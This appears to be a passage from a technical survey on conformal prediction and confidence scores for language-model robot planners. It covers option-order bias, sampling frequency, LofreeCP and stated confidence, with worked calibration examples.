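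Other tests separate a steady preference for some letters from answers that merely change with the order. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options of law-school admission questions changed 0.5% to 6.2% of answers from frontier models such as GPT-5 (2025), and 25% to 30% of answers from small ones. Gains and losses balanced out, so the small models were unstable but did not favour a position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows that when every option is tried in every position, the unevenness of a model's answers over the letters equals the share of questions on which order changes the answer, times the unevenness of the answers to those questions. That share shrinks as accuracy rises, but the unevenness on those questions is only weakly related to accuracy. A better planner would then show less bias mainly because fewer of its decisions are close,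 though a robot needs a reliable score for the close ones.

Results on questions without a clear answer give that reading some support. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested several models on judgement questions with five shuffled options. Over 29,580 answers, Claude chose the option listed first 22.1% of the time and the one listed second 18.8%, where an even split would give 20% each. This position bias is statistically significant but much smaller than the GPT-3.5 bias that caused problems for KnowNo.

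Planners that work from camera images need a separate check for the effect of answer order. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) found that, on spatial questions about pictures, models of the LLaVA family always did best when the correct answer came first. Their accuracy with the correct answer in the worst position was between 33% and 67% of their accuracy with it in the best. For Qwen's vision models, the ratio was at least 85%.

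### Averaging over option orders

A robot can reduce letter bias by asking the second question several times, shifting each option by one place each time. With five options, five orders put every option at every letter once. The program then averages each option's probabilities across the orders.

Averaging logarithms works especially well if the bias is a fixed multiplier for each letter. In that case, an option o with unbiased probability c(o), placed at a letter with multiplier w, gets

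log p(o) = log c(o) + log w − log Z,

where Z is the total that makes the five probabilities add up to 1. Over the five orders, every option meets the same five multipliers and the same five values of Z. The last two terms therefore average to the same number for every option, and normalising removes them. The plastic bowl gets its .55 back exactly. Real biases are not this regular, so the correction is only approximate in practice.

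Khan and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities over four option orders raised accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks, from 49.4% to 54.8% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 67.4% to 71.2% for Qwen3-1.7B. They also compared answers from the original option order and its rotations with answers from the reversed order and its rotations. Without averaging, the two sets of answers disagreed on 42% of questions for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. With averaging, they disagreed on 19% and 15%, so averaging over rotations alone leaves a good deal of order sensitivity in small models.

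Averaging over option orders helped more when models were compressed to save memory, as an engineer might do to fit a planner on a robot's own computer. Khan and colleagues simulated storing each weight of Qwen3-0.6B in 4 bits instead of 16. On a question about which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, the compressed model chose option A in all four orders, regardless of its content. The averaged probabilities still favoured the flashlights and batteries, by .38 to .24. Over all questions, averaging raised accuracy by 12.6 points. Compression to 6 bits did no measurable harm.

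In that 4-bit model, averaging also cut the expected calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.33 to 0.09. Rescaling all the scores along one fixed curve could lower that error without improving the ranking, so the gain in accuracy is better evidence that averaging does improve it. Khan and colleagues did not build prediction sets, so they did not test whether averaging lowers the help rate, though it is reasonable to expect that it would.

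In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), language models graded each text ten times on a five-point scale, with the scale either in a fixed order or in balanced rotations. Rotation brought the grades detectably closer to human ones in 8 of 12 comparisons and never made them worse. The gains came with strongly biased models, such as GPT-OSS-20B (2025), which suggests that the extra queries are useful mainly for such models. At the GPT-6 Sol prices used earlier, querying with five option orders would raise the cost of a lettered decision from about 0.9 to 2.6 cents. An engineer can first put the correct answers to some calibration tasks under each letter in turn, and use rotation only if the scores shift.

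Rotating the options cannot correct for clues in their wording. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), models answered four-option legal questions after seeing only the options. GPT-5.6 (2026) chose each position about equally often and still got about half of the answers right. If a planner describes its preferred action in more detail than the others, the model answering the second query may favour that action because of the detail, whatever the order.

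### Letters missing from the returned list

An API that returns only the most likely tokens may leave out some of the letters. Suppose that it returns five tokens for the two-bowl task:

| Token | B (plastic bowl) | D (metal bowl) | A | "The" | "(" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | .54 | .34 | .06 | .03 | .02 |

C and E are missing from the list of tokens the API returns. The listed probabilities add up to .99, so neither C nor E can have a probability above .01, but the list doesn't show which of the two is more likely.

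The engineer has to assign missing letters a value, called a floor. The floor can be zero or the upper bound, but the same rule must apply in calibration and in use. If missing letters get the upper bound in calibration but zero in new tasks, the robot will drop correct actions that the threshold should have included.

Whether the floor does harm depends on how often the *correct* letter is missing. With 400 calibration tasks and ε = 0.1, the threshold is the 40th-lowest score of a correct action. If the floor is zero and the correct letter is missing in 25 tasks, the 40th-lowest score is a measured probability and every missing letter scores below it, so the short list does almost no harm.

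If the correct letter is missing from the returned probabilities in 45 calibration tasks, those tasks all score zero, so the threshold, which is the 40th-lowest score, is also zero. Every option then meets the threshold, and the robot asks for help even when someone wants a Coke and there is only one Coke on the counter. With probabilities for the full vocabulary, the 40th-lowest score might have been .003, which could still exclude options with a probability of .0001.

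Adding a tiny random number to every score breaks the ties without affecting coverage. The threshold then falls at the 40th of 45 random numbers, and each missing letter has about a 13% chance of exceeding it. On a clear task with four missing letters, the robot acts about 57% of the time instead of never. It still asks questions the rest of the time, but chance decides when, which a person would find baffling.

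Raising the allowed error rate ε can be the better remedy. At ε = 0.15, the threshold is the 60th-lowest score, so the 45 tasks whose correct letter is missing from the list no longer matter. In general, the list is long enough if the correct letter is missing in fewer than ⌊(N + 1)ε⌋ calibration tasks.

Missing letters also cause a problem when log probabilities are averaged over orders. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an option missing from the list in one order would be ruled out however well it scored in the other four. Averaging the probabilities themselves avoids this.

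### Later planners: S-ATLAS and CommCP

Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, extended the multiple-choice approach to teams of robots. In their planner, S-ATLAS, the robots choose in turn, and each robot's prompt includes the choices made so far. The options are all the combinations of a skill, such as "grab", and a known object or place; the model does not write them. S-ATLAS queries the model once for each option, so a long list makes every decision slow. Three robots with 20 possible actions each require 60 scores per step, while treating the team as one robot would require scoring all 8,000 joint actions.

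One threshold covers every choice by every robot, based on the same lowest-score rule that KnowNo uses for multi-step tasks. When a robot's set holds more than one action, the robots first try again in a different order, and they ask a person only after a fixed number of attempts. The order can affect set sizes even though it changes little in the prompt apart from the robot's number and the earlier choices. Letter scores are similarly sensitive to the order of the options.

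The retries weaken the guarantee. Wang and colleagues argue that it still holds because the order of the robots also varies in the calibration data. But the calibration data contain whatever order came up, while the working team stops at the first order that leaves every robot with a single action. Suppose any order leads to a wrong single action 10% of the time, half of first attempts end in single actions, and errors under different orders are independent. One retry then adds 50% × 10%, or 5 percentage points, for an error rate of 15%. Errors under different orders probably overlap heavily, so the real increase should be smaller, but the stated bound no longer follows.

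Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CommCP*, used letter probabilities to decide which messages robots send each other. Two or three robots search a simulated house to answer questions such as whether the washing machine is on. When one robot sees an object, Llama 3 8B (2024) classifies how it relates to what another robot is looking for. Option A means it is the same object, B means the two usually belong together, and C and D mean it isn't worth mentioning. The model first writes an analysis and then gives one letter, so the letter's probability depends on that analysis. The robot sends a message only if A or B has a high enough probability.

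Zhang and colleagues describe this cut-off as conformal, but it works differently from KnowNo's. They set it at the 0.6 quantile of the calibration probabilities for A and the 0.82 quantile for B, so only about 40% of comparable A answers and 18% of B answers pass. A threshold meant to keep the correct answer 95% of the time would sit near the bottom of the calibration scores. Their filter is strict but lacks KnowNo's coverage guarantee. It may suit messages, since a misleading message can send a robot to the wrong room.

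The filter helped. Robots that shared unfiltered messages did about as well as robots that never communicated. Sending the same number of objects as the filter allowed, but choosing them at random, didn't help either. The small model's probabilities were therefore informative about which objects mattered.

CommCP uses a second score to decide when a robot can stop searching. A vision-language model, Prismatic 13B (2024), gives a probability for each of the four possible answers. It also gives a relevance score, which is the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether it is confident given the current view. The robot multiplies each answer's probability by the relevance. If the robot faces a blank wall, the model may give .80 to "the television is off" because most televisions are, but a relevance of .10 lowers the product to .08, and the robot keeps searching. The robot accepts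 an answer when exactly one product exceeds a limit that the user picks by hand, so this step doesn't use conformal prediction.

Both scores need token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give this as their reason for using Llama 3 8B instead of a stronger closed model such as GPT-4V (2023).

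## Counting repeated answers

Sampling frequency provides confidence scores when a provider returns answers but withholds their probabilities. It uses the variation in repeated answers, since a planner that assigns substantial probability to each of two bowls will not pick the same one every time. The engineer sends KnowNo's second query m times, counts how often each option comes back and divides by m. If 20 queries return the plastic bowl 11 times, the metal bowl 7 times and two other options once each, the five scores are .55, .35, .05, .05 and 0.

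Each calibration task gets its own 20 queries, and its score is the share of answers that name the correct action. The threshold comes from the same rank as before. Counts vary by chance between batches of queries, but coverage still holds because this variation affects calibration tasks and new tasks alike. It does make the score less accurate, so the prediction sets are larger and the planner is worse at choosing when to ask for help.

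### What varies between the queries

Sampling temperature is the simplest source of variation. At temperature 1 with reasoning off, the frequency of a letter over many samples approaches the probability that a log-probability would have given in one call, so sampling only adds noise if that log-probability is available. With reasoning on, sampling also captures the variation between chains of reasoning. Near temperature 0, the model almost always gives the same answer, so the most likely answer scores close to 1 even if it is only slightly more likely than the next.

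The engineer can instead change the worked examples in the prompt from one query to the next. The count then measures how much the planner's choice depends on examples unrelated to the task. A planner that picks the plastic bowl after some examples and the metal bowl after others has no good reason for either choice, even if it looks certain on any one prompt.

Shuffling the options between queries keeps a bias towards certain letters from looking like agreement on an action. In a 48-question test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), shuffling lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer from 50% to 29%, though with so few questions the uncertainty ranges overlap. The majority answer kept the same content across orders on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1.

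One batch of queries can combine these sources. For example, five option orders with four samples each also make 20 queries. The program has to translate each letter back into its action before counting, and calibration has to use the same mix that the robot uses in operation.

### How many samples a frequency needs

Under the usual normal approximation, estimating a probability to within e with 95% confidence takes up to (1.96 / (2e))² samples. For e = 0.01, the maximum is 9,604, as Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *API Is Enough*, a paper on conformal prediction without access to a model's internal scores. That many samples are needed when the probability is 0.5, while a probability of 0.1 needs about 3,460.

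With 20 samples, the standard error of a frequency is √(.5 × .5 / 20), or about 0.11, when the true probability is .5. Halving it takes four times as many queries. An error of this size can change what a robot does. Suppose the planner gives the metal bowl a probability of .35 and the threshold is .30, so the metal bowl needs 6 of the 20 answers to stay in the prediction set. About a quarter of the time it gets 5 or fewer, and the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking. The rest of the time, with the same counter and instruction, the robot asks.

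Su and colleagues argue that an answer's frequency need not accurately estimate its probability, because conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores. They drew 20 answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Llama 2 7B (2023) and found that the more often an answer came up, the higher its average probability under the model. This supports using frequency in place of probability on average, but in a single task, sampling noise can reorder two scores as close as .35 and .30.

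Prediction sets tended to shrink when Su and colleagues raised the number of samples from 10 to 40, most clearly at low error rates. At an error rate of 0.2, however, 15 samples gave larger sets than 10. Of the five temperatures they tested between 0.5 and 1.5, 0.75 gave the smallest sets.

### Ties and zeros

The number of times an action appears in m samples can take only m + 1 values. With 20 samples, the 400 scores in a calibration set share 21 possible values, so many of them tie. Suppose the correct action never appears in 30 tasks, appears once in 25 and appears more often in the rest. At ε = 0.1 the threshold is the 40th-lowest score, which is .05. All 25 tied tasks meet it, so the threshold covers 370 of the 400 tasks, or 92.5%, which is 2.5 points above the 90% target. Any wrong option that appears at least once also enters the prediction set.

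Zeros do more damage. The nine calibration tasks from the first section had correct actions with scores from .95 down to .10. If those scores are the planner's true probabilities, five samples per task might give this:

| Calibration task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's probability for the correct action | .95 | .90 | .85 | .80 | .70 | .60 | .50 | .30 | .10 |
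| Times sampled, out of 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling frequency | 1 | 1 | .8 | .8 | .8 | .6 | .4 | 0 | 0 |

Five samples have about a 10% chance of missing both of the last two actions. At ε = 0.2 the rank is still 8, but the eighth-smallest nonconformity score is now 1, so the confidence threshold falls from 0.30 to 0. Every option then enters the prediction set and the robot always asks for help, as happens when letters are missing from an API's list. At ε = 0.3 the threshold would be 0.4, and the robot could again act alone on clear tasks.

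Twenty samples almost never miss an action with a probability of .30, but they miss one with a probability of .10 about 12% of the time (.9 to the power 20).

KnowNo gives a multi-step task the lowest score among its steps, so one miss sets the whole task's score to zero. If an action has a probability of about .14, 20 samples will miss it about 5% of the time. At that rate, a task with five independent steps has at least one miss 23% of the time (1 − .95⁵). The threshold for 85% coverage would then be zero, because more than 15% of tasks would score zero. Raising the number of samples from 20 to 31 cuts the miss rate to about 1% per step and about 5% for the whole task.

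### KnowNo's Ensemble Set

Ren and colleagues encountered zero counts when they compared KnowNo with a sampling baseline called Ensemble Set. The baseline queries the planner with 20 prompts, each containing a random selection of worked examples, and counts the answers. It then adds options to a set, from most to least frequent, until their combined frequency exceeds 1 − ε. With the counts above and ε = 0.15, the plastic bowl's frequency of .55 is below the .85 threshold. Adding the metal bowl brings the total to .90, so the robot asks about the two bowls.

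Ensemble Set uses ε directly as a cut-off on the counts, without calibrating it on tasks with known answers. It is not a conformal method, so it does not guarantee that its sets contain the correct action 85% of the time. If all 20 answers agree on a wrong action, the set contains only that action at every value of ε, and the robot carries it out.

In the simulated tabletop tasks, Ren and colleagues found that Ensemble Set reached high success rates with little help when ε was fairly large. At smaller values it stopped improving, because in some scenes none of the 20 prompts led the model to the correct option. It also needed 20 times as much inference as the other methods, so Ren and colleagues dropped it from their later experiments. They left combining such counts with conformal prediction to future work.

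Conformal calibration would have exposed the problem, though it would not have recovered the missing options. With enough scores of zero, the robot asks for help every time. Its owner would notice that, but could mistake a wrong action carried out confidently for normal behaviour.

### When the correct answer was never sampled

A threshold of zero restores coverage only if there is a list of options beyond the model's sampled answers. If the candidates are only the answers that the model produced, a correct answer that it never produced cannot enter the set at any threshold. Su and colleagues give such an answer an infinite nonconformity score, so their method can reach a target coverage only if the model's samples include the correct answer often enough. With Vicuna 7B (2023), the lowest error rate they report for trivia questions is 0.475.

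In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues add a label for everything the model has not yet produced. To score it, they estimate the probability that the correct answer is still unseen. They use the Good–Turing formula, which divides the number of answers that appeared exactly once by the number of queries. If 20 queries return one answer 10 times, another 7 times and three others once each, the estimate is 3/20, or .15.

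A sampled answer with estimated probability p has the nonconformity score 1 − p, and the "everything else" label has 2 − p. The label's score is at least 1 and a sampled answer's is at most 1, so the label enters a prediction set only after every sampled answer has. A robot would ask a multiple-choice question if the set didn't include the label, and would ask the person to state the action in their own words if it did.

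Noorani and colleagues also let the number of queries vary by task. They estimate that one more query would lower the unseen probability by 2N₂/t², where t is the number of queries so far and N₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice. With two such answers after 10 queries, the estimated reduction is .04. They stop querying when the reduction falls below a limit, which they choose to keep the average number of queries within a budget.

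Noorani and colleagues' method used the label much less often than two earlier methods that made the same average number of queries. When Mixtral 8x7B (2023) answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K at a target coverage of 95%, the label appeared in 16% of the new method's sets, against 70% and 61% for the earlier methods. On questions about dates, at a target of 70%, it appeared in 25% of the new method's sets, against 32% and 51%. The earlier methods do not have the label, so Noorani and colleagues had to add it, and the results varied a good deal between random splits of a few hundred questions. The new method's sets also contained more sampled answers, so a robot using it would ask fewer open questions but offer longer lists.

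### LofreeCP

Su and colleagues deal with ties by adding two terms to the frequency. Their method, LofreeCP (short for "logit-free conformal prediction"), gives a sampled answer the nonconformity score

N = −F + λ₁H − λ₂S,

where a lower value means that the model favours the answer more.

F is the sampling frequency.

H is the normalised entropy of all the answers to that question, −Σ F log F / log m. It is 0 if all m answers agree and 1 if all differ. Suppose an answer comes up 7 times out of 20 in two different tasks. If the other 13 answers all agree, H is about .22. If they are all different, H is about .77, and the answer that came up 7 times gets a worse score. H is the same for every answer in a task, so it moves all of that task's scores up or down together relative to those of other tasks.

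S is the similarity between an answer and the most common answer to the same question. The method measures it by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. When two answers in the same task have the same count, the method uses S to favour the one closer to the most common answer. The most common answer itself gets no similarity term.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the influence of the last two terms. Su and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of .05 for each and picked the best pair on a separate validation set, which held a quarter of their data, or 2,500 examples for the trivia questions. A robot's owner with 400 labelled tasks would have to take the validation tasks out of the calibration set or label more. The paper's pseudocode leaves out the minus sign before F, but the formula in its text is correct.

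The extra terms made the answer sets smaller. On TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions with short written answers, sets averaged nearly 6.5 answers with frequency alone and 4.27 with the full formula, at an error rate of 0.2. Frequency alone also overshot its coverage target the most, as expected with many ties.

The main comparison tested LofreeCP against three conformal methods that use the model's probabilities. The table gives average set sizes, and its last column shows the smallest average among those three methods. WebQuestions consists of questions that people typed into a search engine.

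| Questions and model | Error rate | LofreeCP | Best probability-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 13B | 0.2 | 2.19 | 2.25 |
| | 0.25 | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| | 0.3 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| TriviaQA, WizardLM 13B | 0.25 | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| | 0.3 | 1.92 | 2.15 |
| WebQuestions, Llama 2 13B | 0.35 | 5.33 | 4.54 |
| | 0.4 | 2.68 | 2.86 |
| | 0.45 | 1.60 | 1.81 |

LofreeCP had the smaller prediction sets in most settings. Its two clear losses each came at the strictest error rate tried for that model and question set. A likely reason is that a strict target lowers the threshold to where answers appeared only once or twice. Counts carry little information there, but probabilities can still be used to distinguish plausible answers from absurd ones. This matters for robots, which tend to work at strict targets.

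These comparisons also favour counting because, on both sets of written questions, the competing methods scored an answer by the probability of its whole text, adjusted for length. Ren and colleagues found that sentence probabilities gave larger prediction sets and more requests for help than lettered options did, so outperforming sentence probabilities does not show that counting outperforms lettered options.

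The test on MMLU comes closer, since the model chose among four options. Su and colleagues drew 20 samples per question from Llama 2 13B and set the error rate at 0.2. Across 16 subjects, LofreeCP had the smallest sets in nine and tied for the smallest in three. The probability-based methods had smaller sets mainly in business subjects, where they suspect the model's probabilities were more accurate.

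These results all come from question answering with open models from 2023, with no robot involved. The similarity term is the part least likely to carry over to robot planning. "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "put the metal bowl in the microwave" differ by one word, so their similarity is close to the maximum. If the plastic bowl is the most common answer, the term ranks the metal bowl above other options with the same count, even though microwaving metal could start a fire.

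### Counts compared with probabilities

Two papers that build prediction sets from sampling frequency acknowledge that probabilities would work better where they are available. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), which uses set size to decide when one model should pass a question to the next, says that log-probabilities give finer resolution. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) says that they give tighter sets.

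The measured results are more mixed. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, drew 20 answers at temperature 1 from each of six open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They computed the entropy of the answer counts and the entropy of the model's own probabilities, then compared how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is scored as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. MedMCQA and MedQA consist of medical exam questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

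| Average AUROC over six models | Entropy of probabilities | Entropy of 20 counts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | .661 | .673 |
| MedMCQA | .618 | .626 |
| MMLU-Pro | .654 | .658 |
| MedQA | .599 | .598 |

Counting repeated answers did better than using the token probabilities on three of the four sets, by about a point at most. Yang and Liu describe the two methods as essentially equivalent, which fits the results better than their claim elsewhere in the paper that counting outperforms. Each answer was a single token, so the probabilities fully describe the distribution from which the 20 samples were drawn, and the samples cannot add information about it. Counting may have had a small advantage because the same 20 samples also determined which answer was treated as the model's choice.

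Entropy gives one score for a whole question, so it can help rank tasks by difficulty but cannot be used to choose which options belong in a set. The study therefore supports using counts to find hard tasks, though both signals were weak in these small models, with all four AUROC values below 0.7.

Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers on conformal prediction for language models. Contrary to their expectations, methods without access to the model's internal scores ("logit-free" methods) had smaller prediction sets and missed their coverage targets by less. The gap was wider for open-ended answers. They suggest that counts may avoid known errors in token probabilities, though they do not claim to have shown this. Logit-free methods include many refinements on plain counting, so the finding fits Su and colleagues' results that frequency alone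 does poorly but can compete when combined with a way to break ties.

### Reasoning models that repeat their mistakes

Counting repeated answers works only if a planner's wrong answers vary. A reasoning model's chains of reasoning must therefore reach different conclusions when it is wrong, but recent evidence suggests that they often reach the same one.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3 (2025), which can run with its reasoning on or off, so a model can be compared with itself to rule out differences in training or size. Althoubi drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems in each mode, at temperature 0.6, from versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. For each problem with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi computed the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same. If six of the eight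 answers are wrong and five of those six are B, that chance is (5 × 4)/(6 × 5), or .67.

With reasoning on, wrong answers coincided more often in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and both model sizes. The chance that wrong answers coincided rose from .65 to .77 for the smaller model on GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and from .59 to .77 for the larger model on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning models also make fewer mistakes, and those that remain may simply come from harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes made at least two errors, and the increase appeared in all nine cases with enough problems to test.

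Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The correct answer is absent from all eight on only some of those problems, so reasoning should also produce fewer zeros in a calibration set. The threshold would then be higher and the robot would ask its owner fewer questions, but on tasks where the planner is still wrong, the counts would more often suggest certainty.

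Reasoning is only one cause of confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning stage, was confidently wrong for every person who ran the test on 28% of the GPQA cases, and for at least one person on 50%. These people used different prompts, so one unlucky batch of answers does not explain this model's errors. Some of the questions may have had faulty answer keys.

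Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how well agreement separates right from wrong answers in three open reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b (2025). On science and engineering questions, the average AUROC of agreement was .67 with two samples, .73 with five and .76 with eight. On humanities questions, it rose from .63 to .71. Two samples can only agree or differ, and the resulting ties probably explain part of the low AUROC with two samples. For gpt-oss-20b, agreement was less informative with long reasoning than with short, even when Del and colleagues matched the total number of tokens.

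Averaging two scores, the agreement among samples and the confidence the model wrote beside its answer, worked better than drawing more samples. On the science and engineering questions, this average reached .80 with two samples, higher than agreement alone reached with eight.

These tests used exam questions, where a wrong answer is a mistake about facts. When an instruction is ambiguous, the planner instead lacks information that reasoning cannot supply. If someone asks a robot to put "that drink" in the drawer and the counter holds an orange soda and a Pepsi, a reasoning planner might pick the Pepsi all 20 times because every chain of reasoning ends in the same guess. The Pepsi's share of the answers would then be 1, and the robot would not ask which drink the person meant.

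Before deployment, an engineer can count the calibration tasks in which all the samples agree on a wrong action. With 400 tasks and ε = 0.1, 40 such tasks are enough to lower the threshold to zero. With fewer, the robot can act alone on clear tasks, but on a new task of this kind it will carry out the wrong action without asking. Extra samples at the same settings will rarely help, because the planner keeps giving the same answer. Changing the worked examples or the order of the options may reveal that the agreement depended on the prompt.

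## Stated confidence, self-evaluation and a second model as judge

A planner that does not return log-probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra, can still answer questions about its own plan. Some of these questions produce a score that conformal prediction can use, and others produce only a decision.

### Five ways to ask

Suppose the planner has already listed five options for the two-bowl task, with the plastic bowl at B and the metal bowl at D. The engineer could ask any of these questions:

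| Form | Question | Reply | Score for each option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one action | "What will you do next, and how likely is it to be right, from 0 to 100?" | an action and a number | no, only for the proposed action |
| Stated confidence, every option | "For each option from A to E, give the probability that it is the right next step." | five numbers | yes |
| Self-evaluation | "Proposed step: put the metal bowl in the microwave. Is this correct? Answer yes or no." | one word per option | yes, after conversion to a number |
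| Written set | "Which of these options could be right?" | a list of letters | no, each option is in or out |
| Certainty label | "You plan to use the plastic bowl. Are you certain or uncertain?" | one word | no |

A percentage for one action leaves the other four options without a score. If the planner proposes the plastic bowl at 90%, an engineer could split the remaining 10% evenly, but the other options would then all score .025 and enter the prediction set together or not at all. The robot would either ask about all five options or not ask.

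Self-evaluation produces a "yes" or "no" that the engineer has to turn into a number. If log-probabilities are available, the score is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). If only text is available, the engineer can repeat the question and count the yeses, which produces ties just as counting answers does. Asking 20 times about each of five options would cost about 43 cents per decision at GPT-6 Sol's prices with reasoning off, and about 93 cents with it on. Asking once per option for a percentage is much cheaper.

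Self-evaluation asks about each option separately, so the scores need not add up to 1. That helps when several options fit. Three equally good options would each get a letter probability of about .33 and could all miss a threshold of .50, but separate questions could give each one .90. The question's wording also matters. If the instruction doesn't settle which bowl the person means, "Is this correct?" has no clear answer, but "Could this be what the person wants?" does.

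### Prompt Set and Binary

In 2023, Ren and colleagues tested two alternatives to KnowNo, called Prompt Set and Binary. In Prompt Set, the planner writes its options as usual and then, given a second prompt with worked examples, lists the letters of every option that might be right. In Binary, the planner writes a single action and then, given a second prompt, labels it "Certain" or "Uncertain".

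Neither Prompt Set nor Binary uses ε, so a user who wants 95% of tasks to succeed instead of 85% can only rewrite the prompt and test it again. In the simulated tabletop tasks, with a target of 85% and 200 trials per method and type of ambiguity, both methods had success rates further from the target than KnowNo's. Prompt Set had the worst trade-off between success and requests for help of any method tested. Binary did well at some success levels, but it has no list of options to show the person when the robot asks for help.

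Conformal calibration can't make a coarse score finer. Suppose an engineer asks the model to write a set of options and scores listed options 1 and the rest 0. With 400 calibration tasks and ε = 0.15, the threshold is the 60th-lowest score. If the written sets miss the correct action in 30 tasks, the threshold is 1 and the sets stay as the model wrote them. Their coverage is about 92.5%, and the user can't lower it towards the 85% target to get fewer questions. If they miss it in 70 tasks, the threshold is 0, so every option enters every set and the robot always asks for help. Similarly, a certainty label can only be trusted or ignored. Asking for a written set 20 times and counting how often each option appears would give a graded score, but it would take 20 queries per task.

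Binary's prompt may also have been weaker than it could have been. In one of the two worked examples printed in the paper, the instruction is to put a yellow box in front of a "cyan receptacle", which in these tasks means the blue bowl, but the example's action puts it in front of the blue *block* and is labelled "Certain". Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could strengthen both methods, but when they fine-tuned GPT-3 it overfitted, even with thousands of examples.

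### High numbers and tied numbers

Language models often state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, which does no harm if the scores keep the same order across tasks.

The damage comes when different levels of confidence end up as the same number. Suppose a planner writes 95 for any action with an underlying score of .80 or more, 90 for scores from .30 up to .80, and 10 for anything lower. The nine calibration tasks from the first section become:

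| Calibration task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying score of the correct action | .95 | .90 | .85 | .80 | .70 | .60 | .50 | .30 | .10 |
| Stated confidence | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

In the two-bowl task, the planner now writes 90 for each bowl and 10 for each of the other options.

| ε | Threshold, underlying scores | Options kept | Threshold, stated confidence | Options kept |
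|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .10 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.2 | .30 | 2 | 90 | 2 |
| 0.3 | .50 | 1 | 90 | 2 |
| 0.4 | .60 | 0 | 90 | 2 |

At ε = 0.1, the three unlikely options have the same score as the hardest calibration task, so the robot offers the person the whole list. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.4 changes nothing because the threshold stays at 90, which covers eight of the nine calibration tasks even when the user asks for only 60%. No value of ε in the table lets the robot act alone.

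Real models bunch their numbers like this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers to each maths question from three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below .50, and the wrong answers had the same few high values as the right ones. The models were rating only the one answer they had chosen. A model that rates five options side by side will probably give the unlikely ones low numbers, so ties should mostly affect close calls like the two bowls.

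A finer scale reduces ties. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to state its confidence in several formats and measured AUROC on maths benchmarks. AUROC was .736 with the words "low", "medium" and "high", .790 with a digit from 0 to 9, and .818 with a probability. Averaging several replies also reduces ties. For example, 90, 95, 85 and 95 average to 91.25, which falls between the model's usual values.

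### How well stated confidence ranks answers

Two papers from 2022 established the main forms of this approach. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, which they called P(True). The estimates improved when the model first saw several of its own sampled answers, which is a reason to show a planner all five options before asking about one. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to write a confidence next to its answers without using its token probabilities. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses the name P(True) more loosely, for any confidence a model gives when asked about its own response, and describes such estimates as compatible with conformal methods, which need a score as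 input.

Many studies of stated confidence report expected calibration error (ECE), but ranking matters more for a robot. A model that outputs 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores are the same for easy and hard tasks.

Wang and colleagues found that the two measures can move in opposite directions. They trained Qwen3-8B once with their own method, CalibSFT, and once with an existing method, RLCR. CalibSFT fine-tunes the model on examples whose confidence reflects how often the model solved the question. RLCR uses reinforcement learning with the reward z − (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The general questions are mostly trivia and reading comprehension.

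| Qwen3-8B | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, general | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained for confidence | .719 | .344 | .657 | .469 |
| CalibSFT only | .799 | .142 | .612 | .255 |
| RLCR only | .824 | .145 | .694 | .312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | .863 | .086 | .713 | .182 |

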